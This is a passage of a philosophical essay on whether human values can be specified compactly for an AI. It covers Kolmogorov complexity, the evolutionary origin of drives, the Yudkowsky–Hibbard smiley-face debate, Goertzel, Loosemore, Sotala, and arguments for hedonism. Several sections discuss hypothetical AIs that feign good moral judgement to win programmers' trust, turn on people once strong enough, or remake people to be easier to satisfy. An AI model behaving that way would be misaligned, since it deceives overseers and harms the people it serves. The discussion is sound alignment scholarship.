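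A final difficulty is that the count concerns an exact specification, whereas the thesis concerns getting enough of the value. If 500 of the 1,000 bytes could be anything without serious loss, a specification of about 500 bytes would be good enough. A ten-byte specification would still be very unlikely unless nearly all of the bytes were dispensable. Much of the counting argument's force therefore depends on value being fragile, and the argument is strongest if Yudkowsky is right that getting 950 of the 1,000 bytes correct might secure nothing.

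### Chaitin's theorem

The counting argument gives only odds, and a defender of the thesis might hope for a proof that some particular specification has no shorter equivalent. For long enough specifications there can be no such proof. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin established this in work that *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) dates to 1971–1974. His theorem applies to formal systems, meaning fixed sets of axioms with mechanical rules of proof, such as the ZFC axioms of set theory. For every such system that proves only truths about complexity, there is a bound $c$ such that the system cannot prove

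$$K(x) > n$$

for any particular string $x$ when $n$ is larger than $c$.

The proof uses a program that goes through all the system's proofs in order until it finds one that ends in a statement of the form "$K(y) > n$", for a number $n$ fixed in advance, and then prints $y$. The program has to contain the axioms and rules, which take a fixed number of bits $a$, and the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, so its length is about $a + \log_2 n$. If $a$ is 5,000 and $n$ is 6,000, that is about 5,013 bits. If the program found such a proof, it would print $y$ using about 5,013 bits, although the system had proved that printing $y$ takes more than 6,000. That is a contradiction, so the program must search forever, and no such proof exists.

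The limit seems to be fairly low, and Baez (2016) calls it "surprisingly low" in *Surprises in Logic*. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates this by supposing that the complexity of ZFC is 5,000 bits. Almost all 6,000-bit strings are more complex than that, but ZFC could not prove this for any of them. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) puts the limit at no more than roughly 100,000 for most natural choices of system and language. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective* reports the philosopher Panu Raatikainen's objection that the limit depends strongly on the choice of programming language.

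Yudkowsky's imaginary 1,000-byte specification has 8,000 bits, which is above the first of these figures and well below the second. A page of Python, at perhaps 3,000 characters or 24,000 bits, also falls between them. Whether the theorem rules out a proof that either is incompressible therefore depends on details that nobody has fixed. On either figure, it would rule out a proof that a million-byte specification was incompressible. But the thesis doesn't require a proof that strong. To show that value has no ten-byte specification, it would be enough to prove a complexity of more than 80 bits, which the theorem doesn't prevent.

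The theorem also assumes unlimited running time. If a description only counts when it runs within some fixed time, one could in principle run every short program up to that limit and check its output. In practice there are too many to run, about $2^{81}$ of ten bytes or fewer, and there is no agreed specification of value to compare the outputs with. So Chaitin's theorem is only a partial excuse for the lack of a central demonstration, and the missing specification is the more basic problem.

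A lack of proof doesn't make the thesis doubtful either. Someone who tosses a coin a million times can be practically certain that the record of heads and tails has no short description, even though no standard system could prove it. But they can be certain only because they know how the record was produced. A stranger who found the same string on a disk couldn't rule out that it was an excerpt from the binary digits of pi. To be similarly confident that human value has no short description, we would need to know something about where it came from.

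### A simple core for facts but not for values

Yudkowsky accepts that some apparently sprawling subjects have a simple core, and his main example is finding out the truth. Natural selection tested human ancestors on questions such as where to find fruit, whether brightly coloured snakes are poisonous, and who was plotting against them. Their descendants later discovered General Relativity. He says this is because the same few principles apply to all factual questions, and they amount to preferring hypotheses that are simpler and that match the evidence. Ancestors who did well enough on the old questions had picked up enough of these principles for their descendants to answer new ones, and he expects an AI to generalise in the same way.

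He thinks ethics has no such core and consists of many independent parts. If so, an AI that acts well on moral problems A, B and C may act badly on an unfamiliar problem D. His answer to the example of the planets is that their positions have a short description because gravity is a simple core, and value has nothing comparable.

However, the contrast mostly restates the thesis. The evidence about ethics is that Frankena's list has more than one item and that many of the items seem to lack simple definitions. A proposer who believes in a hidden core would dispute that this is enough to prove the thesis. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can settle the question definitely without first adopting a metaethics, an account of what moral claims are about.

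People extend their values to new situations, sometimes rather successfully. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, gives the example of American property law, which traditionally held that a landowner controlled the air above the land without limit. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. The example fits both sides of the debate over whether human value has a simple core. Someone who believes in such a core could say that the judges were applying it, and Yudkowsky could say that they were drawing on a large stock of human values, including the value of travel.

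An AI that handled unfamiliar moral problems well would be more interesting evidence. Yudkowsky advises suspicion of such an AI, because he thinks it is much more likely to have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. This is a sensible safety precaution, but he bases it on prior confidence in the thesis. The AI's success therefore can't count as independent support for the thesis, and critics will reasonably complain that he has discounted the most obvious evidence against it.

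### How evolution produced many separate drives

Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) sets out the evolutionary argument, which tries to explain why value would lack a core. Natural selection has a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism leaves, including those passed on through relatives. In principle, selection could have produced animals that wanted only to maximise fitness and worked out everything else as a means to that end. Such an animal would eat because it knew starving animals don't reproduce, and it would have no interest in sex with contraception.

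Evolution couldn't take this route, because for most of its history no brain could represent such an abstract goal or plan that far ahead. Instead, brains evolved to reward things that tended to lead to reproduction, such as sweet and fatty food, sex, helping siblings, forming alliances and discovering important truths. An animal that liked the taste of apples would eat sugar in autumn and be more likely to survive the winter and mate in spring, without needing to know why.

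When human ancestors became capable of long-range planning, they used it to get more of the rewards they already had. This was a much smaller change than rebuilding the brain around fitness. So people still pursue those rewards even when doing so no longer helps reproduction, for example by inventing condoms. Yudkowsky calls the result "a thousand shards of desire".

This argument is better evidence than a list of failures because it gives a reason why a short theory might not exist. It also addresses the most obvious short candidate, evolutionary fitness. Fitness is a simple criterion that shaped human wants, but it is not what people want, and an AI that maximised it might fill the galaxies with efficient replicators. A short description of the process that shaped human wants therefore doesn't pick out a good future.

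The conclusion is still fairly weak. According to a summary quoted in *[SEQ RERUN] Thou Art Godshatter*, there is no reason, given this origin, to expect human values to be simple. That removes a reason to believe in simplicity but does not show how long a specification would have to be. "A thousand" is also a figure of speech. The essay names perhaps twenty drives, which would fit on a page if they had crisp definitions.

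More detailed biology gives this case a little support. A commenter on the LessWrong post *mechanisms too simple for humans to design* describes an innate connection between two particular groups of brain cells that makes a malnourished body spend less energy on heat. Nothing in the chemistry of proteins favours this connection over countless useless ones, so the genome must specify it. The commenter says the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds or a few thousand such idiosyncratic cell groups. If human desires depend on wiring of this kind, full definitions of those desires could be long. But people don't value heat regulation for its own sake, and it is unclear how much of the wiring matters to a good future.

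### The psychological evidence

In one experiment that Muehlhauser and Helm describe, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed each man the photograph he had chosen, or sometimes secretly the other one, and asked him to explain his choice. Very few of the men noticed the switch, and the rest readily explained a choice they hadn't made. One said he liked the woman's smile, although the woman he had picked looked solemn.

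They also report that people's moral judgements change with the smell of fresh bread, a foul odour too faint to notice, and whether they feel clean.

These findings show that people are bad at reporting their own values, which makes those values hard to specify. They don't show that a specification must be long, since even a short rule can be hidden from introspection. Most people would regard the influence of the smells as a mistake and wouldn't want an AI to preserve it. Counting every such influence as part of human value would make the specification longer than anyone wants.

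The evidence about how brains represent value is more relevant. Muehlhauser and Helm describe two valuation processes, one that repeats whatever brought rewards before and another that plans with a model of the world. The brain may also calculate the value of a single object by adding up the values of its many properties, and the result changes with attention and ownership. These processes look complicated, but Muehlhauser and Helm also suggest that the planning system might contain a "hidden" utility function, a consistent set of preferences obscured by the cruder, reward-repeating system. If people endorsed only the hidden function on reflection, the description an AI needed could be much shorter than a description of the whole valuation system.

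### The size of the genome and the role of learning

The genome limits how much of this can be innate. It has about 3 billion bases, and since each is one of four chemical letters, each carries 2 bits. This comes to

$$3 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits},$$

or 750 megabytes. It is a loose upper bound, because the same genome also has to specify livers and bones, and much of it may do nothing.

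Yudkowsky tried to find a tighter bound in his 2007 post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. He argued that because copying errors affect about one base in a hundred million per generation, selection among mammals could preserve only about a hundred million meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes. But neither his own simulation nor a version rewritten by the computer scientist Wei Dai confirmed this, and Yudkowsky advised readers not to cite the calculation. Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, calculates limits of this kind for simple models of sexual and asexual reproduction. The figure of 750 megabytes has the advantage of not depending on any such model.

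The bound depends on the cell that reads the DNA, much as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. A commenter on *mechanisms too simple for humans to design* doubts that a lizard's DNA in a human egg would produce a lizard. Even ignoring the cell, the bound is 750 million bytes, or 750,000 times the 1,000 bytes in Yudkowsky's illustration. If only a thousandth of the genome concerned what people want, that would still leave 750,000 bytes. The genome is therefore large enough for the thesis to be true, but that doesn't show it is true, because a few dozen crude drives might take up very little of the genome.

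A critic of the thesis has a better reply when it comes to the values people acquire during their lives. Sotala, then a researcher at MIRI, proposes that human values are concepts that group situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the person comes to value those situations for their own sake. Feelings spread from one situation to related ones, as when someone who is assaulted comes to fear the street where it happened. Sotala compares this with a program by the AI company DeepMind that learned to play 49 Atari video games about as well as a professional games tester, using the same algorithm and settings for every game. A critic could conclude that a short learning rule and some innate rewards generate the whole variety of human values, although Sotala doesn't draw this conclusion.

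If the critic is right, Yudkowsky's claim that no simple rule generates the facts about value needs qualifying. But a learning rule needs experiences to produce values. A commenter on the same LessWrong post notes that the code for training an AI model often contains far less information than the trained model, and that a brain could likewise end up with much more information than its DNA. The same rule would also produce different values from different experiences. So a direct specification of human value would have to include either the experiences or what the rule learned from them, neither of which looks short.

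A programmer could instead give an AI the rule and let it observe human lives, but that would be an indirect specification. Yudkowsky recommends something similar in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011): that an AI learn human values in detail and inherit them as a starting point for further reflection.

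## The case that the failures refute only their targets

Several people whose proposals are used as cautionary examples have answered their critics. They complain that the critics chose weak or outdated versions of their ideas, read those versions uncharitably, and assumed a machine that maximises its goal regardless of what anyone meant by it. These complaints should be judged separately, because one can be true when another is false. A critic might, for example, choose a weak version of a proposal but read it correctly.

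### The exchange of June 2006

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter on AI risk for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom was editing. The draft quoted Hibbard's 2001 plan and raised the prospect of molecular smiley faces. Hibbard objected on public mailing lists, and the two argued until mid-June.

One of Hibbard's objections was that he had changed his mind since the 2001 plan, which fixed the trained recogniser of happiness permanently into the machine. He pointed to a 2004 paper in which the recogniser keeps learning. It gets its reward when the people it currently recognises agree with its judgements. A separate process learns how to behave and gets its reward from people's happiness, as the recogniser currently defines it.

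Yudkowsky openly explained why he had used the older text. The book's editors wanted him to quote specific people, and he thought it unfair to hold anyone to what they had said in conversation or a hasty email. He had read Hibbard's book online, then searched Hibbard's journal articles for a passage with the same ideas. He would have liked to use AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent, but introducing it would have taken too much space. He therefore chose Hibbard for being quotable, which doesn't show that Hibbard's proposal was hard to refute. He also described the source as a peer-reviewed AI journal, but the text was a three-page column in *Computer Graphics* that began by explaining that it was about machine intelligence rather than visualisation.

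Yudkowsky offered to add a footnote about the 2004 paper and a link to Hibbard's rebuttal, but he kept the quotation. He saw no relevant difference between the plans. He imagined a machine that seeks human agreement producing a mass of tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" in place of the smiley faces.

Hibbard's broader complaint was "you are not demonstrating a general problem". He thought that the army's tank detector and a machine fooled by smiley faces both failed for trivial reasons. He asked Yudkowsky to show that reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns whatever behaviour brings it reward, must go wrong in general. Failing that, Yudkowsky should test a version that met six conditions:

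1. The superintelligence recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and keeps relearning this as people change.
2. It counts a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it has no motive to kill unhappy people.
3. It combines people's happiness, for instance by averaging, in a way that gives it no motive simply to raise or lower their number.
4. It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness, so that it concentrates on helping the unhappy.
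5. It models every person and what makes that person happy in the long term.
6. It models how people's dealings with one another affect their happiness.

Yudkowsky replied that the reasons "are not trivial; they are general". He dismissed the six conditions as "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic" and didn't work out what a machine that met them would do.

### The two datasets

Yudkowsky's argument for generality depends on a distinction between telling two things apart and classifying them. Any computer can tell a photograph of a smiling woman from a drawing of a smiley face, because the two files contain different numbers. But being able to tell them apart doesn't determine whether both belong to the class that earns reward.

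In his example the programmers give the AI fifteen labelled items. They mark three human smiles as positive, and six dogs, three cats, two boats and a car as negative. The AI then becomes superintelligent and meets eighteen new items: three dogs, three cats, two boats, three galaxies, two nanofactories, two human smiles and three smiley faces. The programmers would like it to accept the two smiles and reject the other sixteen items. But a rule that accepts the smiley faces as well, for a total of five, agrees with all fifteen of the original labels. So, for that matter, does every other way of sorting the new items, of which there are

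$$2^{18} = 262{,}144,$$

since none of the labels is about any of them.

More intelligence wouldn't help, because the photographs don't contain the missing information, which is what the programmers want. Yudkowsky illustrates this by reversing the tank story. If the researchers had wanted to detect cloudy weather, and the network had learned to detect tanks from the same photographs, they would have thought it too stupid to recognise a cloud.

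The logic is sound, but the training set is unrealistically simple. None of the negative examples is a human face, so the labels don't distinguish smiling faces from other faces. Yudkowsky fixed this when he restated the example in *Magical Categories*, replacing the dogs with frowns. The negatives still include no drawings, masks or statues, and a competent engineer would add some. But no engineer could include everything that a superintelligence might one day build, so better data would reduce the problem without removing it.

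Hibbard answered on 15 June that people have the same problem and cope with it. They constantly rely on one another to classify things in roughly the same way, which is how they know what other people mean. A sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to do the same if it were rewarded for agreeing with people. It would disagree with some people over ambiguous cases, as people do with one another, but practically everyone agrees that a molecular smiley face is not a human being.

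### Who was right about what

Yudkowsky is right about labels. Hibbard partly concedes this by appealing to consensus, because the consensus is extra information that the machine has to get from people. The appeal also raises the same difficulty again, because the machine now has to recognise agreement, and it might accept agreement that it has extracted by threats.

Hibbard is right that this doesn't show his machine would go wrong. Many rules fit the evidence whenever anyone learns anything, yet a child who has met a few dogs can use the word "dog" correctly. The two datasets give no reason to expect smiley faces instead of smiles. Yudkowsky also insists that the problem is general, which makes the example poor support for the complexity-of-value thesis. If the problem arises for dogs and boats as much as for happiness, it can't be evidence that happiness is unusually complex.

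In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of preferring "drama over reason". He said that Yudkowsky's machine was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley face from a human one. This objection fails against Yudkowsky's reading of the 2001 plan. The recogniser in that plan is fixed before the machine becomes superintelligent, so the machine could know that smiley faces aren't people and still go on making them. The objection works better for the 2004 plan, in which the recogniser keeps improving, so the choice of text mattered more than Yudkowsky acknowledged.

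The AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, took a position between the two in a comment on *Magical Categories*. He thought a superintelligence might turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal, but wouldn't do so by mistake, because intelligence requires reliable abstractions. He also thought maximising happy faces was plainly too shallow a goal to capture the intention behind it.

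In 2008, Hibbard restated his idea as a social contract, under which any mind that wants much more than human intelligence must value the "long-term life satisfaction" of all other intelligent minds. Six years after the exchange, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that the idea had a different fault, because an AI with this goal would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He said another paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, now superseded the 2001, 2004 and 2008 versions. He still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong but called it moot.

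The fault Hibbard found can occur even when all six of his 2006 conditions are met. The AI judges everyone's satisfaction correctly, kills nobody, leaves the size of the population alone and helps the unhappiest people first. It helps them by changing them into people who are easy to please. If Yudkowsky had run the test Hibbard asked for, he could have won it with this example, which is much better than smiley faces. One reader of *Magical Categories* had agreed with Yudkowsky's general point but found the smiley faces wildly implausible, and suggested an AI that puts a contentment drug in the water supply instead.

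The case of the modified humans is also closer to the omission objection. The machine misclassifies nothing, but people lose something that life satisfaction leaves out, such as their wish not to be remade for somebody else's convenience. Hibbard describes the fault as an instance of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Hutter and Daniel Dewey had identified. That diagnosis leaves open whether a different kind of machine could safely pursue a short goal.

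### Machines that don't maximise

In his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Goertzel objects mainly to the kind of machine Bostrom considers. He accepts that value is fragile, and that a short summary of human values conveys the right meaning only within human culture. But he thinks the perverse outcomes Bostrom describes refute only "certain simplistic approaches" to designing and instructing AI, in which programmers write a formula for scoring outcomes and the machine maximises the score. He thinks another kind of AI might absorb complex values through its dealings with people, without anyone writing them down. He admits that such an AI could still learn the wrong lessons, or turn on people once it was strong enough.

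Goertzel doubts that maximisation describes real minds well. In his view, people's goals shift constantly and have only limited influence on what they do, and even OpenCog, his own AI project, is guided but not rigorously driven by its explicit goals. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), he compares people who view a superhuman mind as an optimiser to a dog that views a human as an "eating and mating power". The dog would be partly right but would miss most of what people do.

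Muehlhauser answers that intelligent systems are intelligent because they plan how to reach their final goals instead of following fixed rules. Nobody had a superhuman mind to examine, and Goertzel conceded that reason was far weaker than intuition on both sides.

If Goertzel is right, step 3 of the argument from failed proposals is false for some powerful AIs, because a system that doesn't maximize a score needn't sacrifice what the score leaves out. But this doesn't show that a short goal would be enough. The AI he hopes for would have acquired its values from long experience with people, and a full description of those values would have to include what it had learned. Goertzel is proposing a replacement for the short statement of value, and he calls what the AI would absorb "complex human values".

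### Loosemore and Sotala

Loosemore's 2014 conference paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, goes further and argues that the familiar disaster scenarios are logically incoherent. The version published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) targets three scenarios. The Maverick Nanny puts everyone on a dopamine drip because its programmers told it to maximise human pleasure. The Smiley Tiling Berserker is Yudkowsky's smiley-face machine, and the Gobbling Psychopath comes from computer scientist Steve Omohundro's work on the drives that AIs would have.

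Loosemore, who taught at Wells College, argues that such a machine knows it can make reasoning errors and has overwhelming evidence that its plan is one of them, yet carries out the plan anyway. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, an essay version of the paper, he predicts that a machine built this way would notice the incoherence and modify itself to be more stable and probably safer.

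A reader of the essay replied that the plan isn't a reasoning error if it maximises what the machine is built to maximise. The programmers made the mistake. The plan is an error by the machine's own standard only if the machine's goal is something like doing what the programmers meant. Loosemore may well be right about a machine with that goal, but the goal is an indirect specification, so its success wouldn't refute the complexity-of-value thesis.

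Another reader of Loosemore's essay defended the scenarios as "merely illustrative" of a large number of possible failures, which nobody could guard against by listing them. If the scenarios only illustrate the thesis, debunking them doesn't weaken it, but they also aren't evidence for it.

Sotala, in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, gives what is probably the most persuasive version of Loosemore's case. Suppose programmers train an AI on increasingly hard requests, from stacking coloured blocks and turning off the lights to writing a sonnet and discussing whether a different word would scan. To do all this, the AI must know a good deal about what the programmers intend. An AI that responded to a request for happiness with dopamine drips would be ignoring so much of that knowledge that it should have failed long before, perhaps by writing a sonnet when asked to stack blocks. Sotala agrees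 that many standard thought experiments are misleading for this reason, but he still finds them useful for people who think Asimov's laws would solve the problem.

Sotala separates two claims that he thinks Muehlhauser and Helm conflated. The Indifference Thesis is that an AI can do harm without any hostility, simply because it doesn't care about some of the things people care about. The Difficulty Thesis is that getting AIs to care about human values in the right way is so hard that even careful engineers may fail. Sotala thinks Muehlhauser and Helm's cases support the Indifference Thesis but not the Difficulty Thesis. He once defended the strong form of the Difficulty Thesis himself, but now defends only a Weak Difficulty Thesis, that human values are harder to learn and internalise correctly than most other concepts.

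Sotala offers several reasons why they might be harder. People may draw on something an AI lacks, such as emotional empathy, though he once spoke to someone with very little of it who had been socially successful, and who had believed until a rather late age that crying was a social strategy for getting sympathy. Good behaviour may also depend on the threat of punishment, which would stop working on a very powerful AI. An AI also has different needs. It doesn't eat, so its views about animals could change much faster than those of people who enjoy meat.

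A commenter on Sotala's post thought this understated the danger. A dog-recognition program that errs once in a thousand photographs is good enough as long as the photographs stay ordinary, but an optimiser creates situations its training never covered. If mind-altering drugs never came up in training, "maximize dopamine in the brain" might fit every example the AI had seen. Sotala replied that few people considered dopamine drips while learning their values in childhood, yet most reject the idea as soon as they hear it, so whatever they learned from ordinary cases evidently carries over. The commenter answered that people almost certainly have extra information that a generic learning algorithm would lack.

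They disagree about how hard human value is to learn, whereas the complexity-of-value thesis is about how long a description of it must be. Something with a long description can still be easy to learn, as the vocabulary of a language is for a child. Sotala can therefore abandon the strong Difficulty Thesis and still say, as he does, that complexity of value sounds correct to him.

### Whether deep learning vindicates Hibbard

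In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky draws a comparison with a naive hope from the 1950s, that a neural network trained on winning and losing chess moves could generate winning ones. DeepMind later trained a network to play Go, first on human experts' moves and then on games against itself. Without searching ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source Go program. Go isn't chess, and DeepMind's full system did use search, but learning from examples had gone further than the comparison suggested it could.

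In the early 2020s, commenters on LessWrong argued about whether progress of this kind vindicates Hibbard. His main defender there called the smiley-face story a "superficial strawman version" of a plan to learn happiness from faces, voices and body language. He thought deep learning might produce a reasonable approximation of what people want, even if nobody could specify it formally. Katja Grace, another AI researcher, has drawn a similar lesson from how well networks learn human faces. An opponent replied that the problem had always been whether an AI would care about human values, not whether it would understand them.

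That reply doesn't quite match what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. He said that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", by which he meant conveying the boundaries of concepts like "good", which no set of training examples could fully mark out. If networks learn such boundaries better than he expected, that part of his case is weaker. Timing also matters, because Hibbard's plan requires a good concept of happiness while engineers can still install it as the goal. A superintelligence that works out the concept later has no reason to adopt it.

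The straw man charge is largely fair, since Hibbard's goal was happiness and the most famous outcomes Yudkowsky described come from a machine whose goal is smiles. But the defender who made the charge wasn't optimistic about Hibbard's plan, and Hibbard had already given up the version that aimed at happiness.

Even if deep learning vindicated Hibbard, that would not refute the complexity-of-value thesis. A network with a good concept of happiness holds it in a very large number of learned parameters. People could then give the network a one-line instruction, but the instruction would work because the network supplies the definitions, just as English speakers supply them for Frankena's eighty words.

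Commenters were still citing Yudkowsky's post in January 2025, in a LessWrong discussion of whether the older arguments had misjudged the problem of specifying values. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that alien motives are a problem in some kinds of AI system, but argues that no one should be trying to build those. It proposes AIs that follow instructions safely, and says this approach tolerates more error because what matters most is that the AI rejects opportunities to go rogue. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that tales of AIs that develop a will to survive and seize resources reveal more about people than about language models. This criticizes predictions about how AIs will behave, and has little bearing on whether a short goal would be a good one.

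### What the complaints damage

The complaint about weak targets is justified in Hibbard's case, but it mostly weakens that one example. Yudkowsky used a short column that Hibbard had already revised, and the revised plan also failed, for a better reason. Still, a critic who picks quotable targets learns less about the strongest proposals from each successful refutation, which makes the known failures weaker evidence that other proposals fail too.

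The complaint about uncharitable reading also applies only to some cases. It rules out the example of the molecular smiley faces, but not the people lying motionless on the ground, because there Muehlhauser and Helm defined pleasure explicitly and applied the definition literally. Nor does it rule out Hibbard's modified humans, because that reading of Hibbard's proposal is his own.

The complaint that the cases assume a maximiser is the serious one, because they all depend on step 3. If powerful AIs won't push a goal to its extreme, none of the bad outcomes follows from the goal alone. Whether this also refutes the thesis depends on why the AI behaves well. If it uses learned values to interpret a short instruction, those values are part of the specification, and the specification is long.

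The harder case for the thesis is an AI with no such learning that pursues a short goal only mildly and leaves most of the world alone, which might be quite safe. But Yudkowsky's truth condition is about whether the AI achieves enough of the possible value, and an AI that made a few people somewhat happier and then stopped might achieve very little of it. The thesis could then be true of mild AIs as well, even though giving one a short goal wouldn't lead to catastrophe.

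## The case that a compact theory can survive its counterexamples

A hedonist can agree that a pleasure-maximising AI would leave everyone lying on the ground in bliss and still deny that this would be a disaster. It would be a disaster only if friends, knowledge and freedom matter apart from the pleasure they bring, and critics rarely argue for that. They describe the outcome and rely on the reader's horror, but that reaction could be mistaken.

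Some philosophers accept outcomes that horrify others. Muehlhauser and Helm name Torbjörn Tännsjö as a present-day defender of hedonistic utilitarianism. In 2002 Tännsjö argued that we should accept what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of very happy people. He argued this partly because even comfortable lives may be closer to that level than we like to think. A critic of someone like Tännsjö has to show that the intuition against this outcome is trustworthy, because describing the outcome in more detail achieves nothing.

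### Sinhababu's argument for hedonism

The philosopher Neil Sinhababu argues that such intuitions are not trustworthy. Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, defends ethical hedonism, the view that only pleasure has moral value, by starting from an argument for giving up morality altogether:

1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is wrong.
2. People disagree widely about morality.
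3. Where error about a topic is widespread, we should keep only the beliefs about it that came from a reliable process.
4. If error about morality is widespread, no process for forming moral beliefs is reliable.
5. So error about morality is widespread (from 1 and 2).
6. So we should keep only the moral beliefs that came from a reliable process (from 3 and 5).
7. So no process for forming moral beliefs is reliable (from 4 and 5).
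8. So we should give up all our moral beliefs (from 6 and 7).

Premise 1 assumes that moral claims are objectively true or false. Sinhababu acknowledges that some philosophers deny this, and sets their views aside.

Sinhababu supports premise 2 with the *Odyssey*, in which Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. The poem treats this as a minor event on the way to a happy ending. One could object that such disagreements are really about facts, as when two people who both want to heal the sick disagree about whether a medicine works. Sinhababu replies that the factual beliefs are often rationalisations. People who already think that men should rule women readily believe that women are less rational.

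He supports premise 3 by induction. Most people have never seen their own appendix, but they believe they have one because other people do. Similarly, other people's moral beliefs are full of errors, so ours probably are too.

Premise 4 is plausible for any process that produces most of our moral beliefs, because that process must also have produced most of the errors. This counts against ordinary intuition and against the usual method of moral philosophy, which adjusts principles and intuitions until they fit together, because fitting unreliable beliefs is no reason to accept a principle.

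But a process that produces only a few moral beliefs could still be reliable, and Sinhababu thinks phenomenal introspection is such a process. It means attending to an experience to find out what it is like. Just as someone looking at a lemon can tell that the experience is bright, someone enjoying a meal can tell that the experience is good. This makes premise 4 false, so we don't have to accept step 8. We can keep the belief that pleasure is good and whatever follows from it, but should doubt our other moral beliefs.

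Someone who thinks that freedom is good in itself could answer that moral disagreement isn't so deep. Frankena's list covers a wide range of goods, which suggests that people broadly agree about what is good and agree less about how to weigh different goods. Sinhababu replies to this kind of point that people can agree for bad reasons. For example, if every culture teaches children to provide for their elderly parents, the reason may be that parents do the teaching and benefit from it.

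In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu restates the argument in terms of how reliably a process produces true beliefs. If a process has produced 1,000 beliefs and 954 of them are true, the next one has a 95.4% chance of being true, if we know nothing else about it. He compares introspection on pleasure to Galileo pointing a telescope at Jupiter. The telescope had worked on distant objects on earth, so people had reason to trust what it showed them in the sky.

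We can reliably tell by introspection whether a sound is loud, but introspection may not be able to detect goodness. Carlsmith (2022) makes a similar objection in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*. If goodness is something over and above the natural facts, knowing how pleasure feels doesn't explain how anyone could know about it. If goodness is simply pleasure, knowing how pleasure feels doesn't show that the two are the same. Sinhababu does have a theory of how moral feelings represent value, in which hope and delight accurately represent whatever shares their pleasant character. But he says that defending it would exhaust his readers' patience, and his argument depends heavily on it.

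Having no reliable evidence for other goods is also different from having evidence that there are none. Sinhababu observes this distinction in the first paper, where he says that we should doubt other moral facts, not reject them. In the later essay he concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing, which requires a further assumption, such as a preference for theories with fewer goods.

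### Moral theory as curve fitting

A scientist can always find a curve that passes through every measurement on a graph, but if the measurements contain errors, it is usually a bad curve because it fits the errors too. A straight line that misses several points will often predict better. Beckstead (2013) argues that the same reasoning applies to ethics, with moral intuitions as the measurements and moral theories as the curves. The more error we expect in our intuitions, the more we should rely on how plausible a theory was before we consulted them.

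An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose we have intuitions about twenty cases. A simple theory agrees with seventeen of them, and a complicated theory agrees with all twenty. Before looking at the cases, we thought the simple theory 100 times as likely as the complicated one. If each intuition is correct with probability $r$, and errors are independent, the odds in favour of the simple theory become

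$$100 \times \left(\frac{1-r}{r}\right)^3,$$

because the theories differ only on three cases.

If intuitions are right 60% of the time, the odds still favor the simple theory by about 30 to 1. If they are right 95% of the time, the odds favor the complicated theory by about 69 to 1. The two theories are equally likely when intuitions are right about 82% of the time.

The assumption of independence also matters. Beckstead imagines a compass set to point in roughly the wrong direction. Reading it a hundred times doesn't help much, because every reading contains the same error. If the three intuitions against the simple theory are variations on one case, they may all come from one bias, in which case they should count as one. The odds would then still favor the simple theory by about 5 to 1, even if the intuitions are 95% reliable.

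Beckstead thinks philosophers can be too quick to drop a theory, and his example is the rejection of hedonism about well-being, mainly because of Nozick's experience machine. The philosopher Brian Weatherson has argued similarly about counterexamples to definitions of knowledge. But Beckstead thinks some counterexamples are almost enough by themselves to reject a theory. These show that the theory has consequences its proponents never intended, involve a kind of case they hadn't considered, and concern something ordinary about which people have firm opinions. The AI cases usually have the first two features. Goertzel hadn't wanted a universal orgasm, and Hibbard hadn't wanted an AI that altered people to make them easier to satisfy. The AI cases mostly lack the third feature, because galaxies full of blissful minds are far from ordinary experience.

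The result in the example depended largely on the simple theory's head start of 100 to 1, and Beckstead doesn't claim that simplicity deserves a head start. He leaves that to each reader's standards and mentions that the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin are sceptical about simplicity in ethics. In *A Defense of Basic Prudential Hedonism*, Nelson (2020) makes the most direct attempt to justify a head start for hedonism, here a theory of what makes a life good for the person living it. Nelson counts each theory's fundamental claims about what is good for us. Hedonism makes two, that all pleasures are good and that nothing else is. A theory that adds autonomy makes three, that all pleasures are good, that all autonomy is good, and that nothing else is. If the claims are independent and each has a probability of 1/2, hedonism has a probability of 1/4 and the other theory has a probability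 of 1/8.

However, the claims aren't equally probable. "Only pleasure is good" entails "only pleasure or autonomy is good", so it can't be the more probable of the two, and anyone who takes autonomy seriously will think it much less probable. Nelson himself raises another problem, which is that somebody could coin the word "plautonomy" for anything that is either pleasure or autonomy, and then state the rival theory in two claims as well. This is a smaller version of the difficulty with Kolmogorov complexity. Nelson treats simplicity only as a tiebreaker, so even if the count is right, he first has to show that the intuitions against hedonism carry no weight.

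### The experience machine

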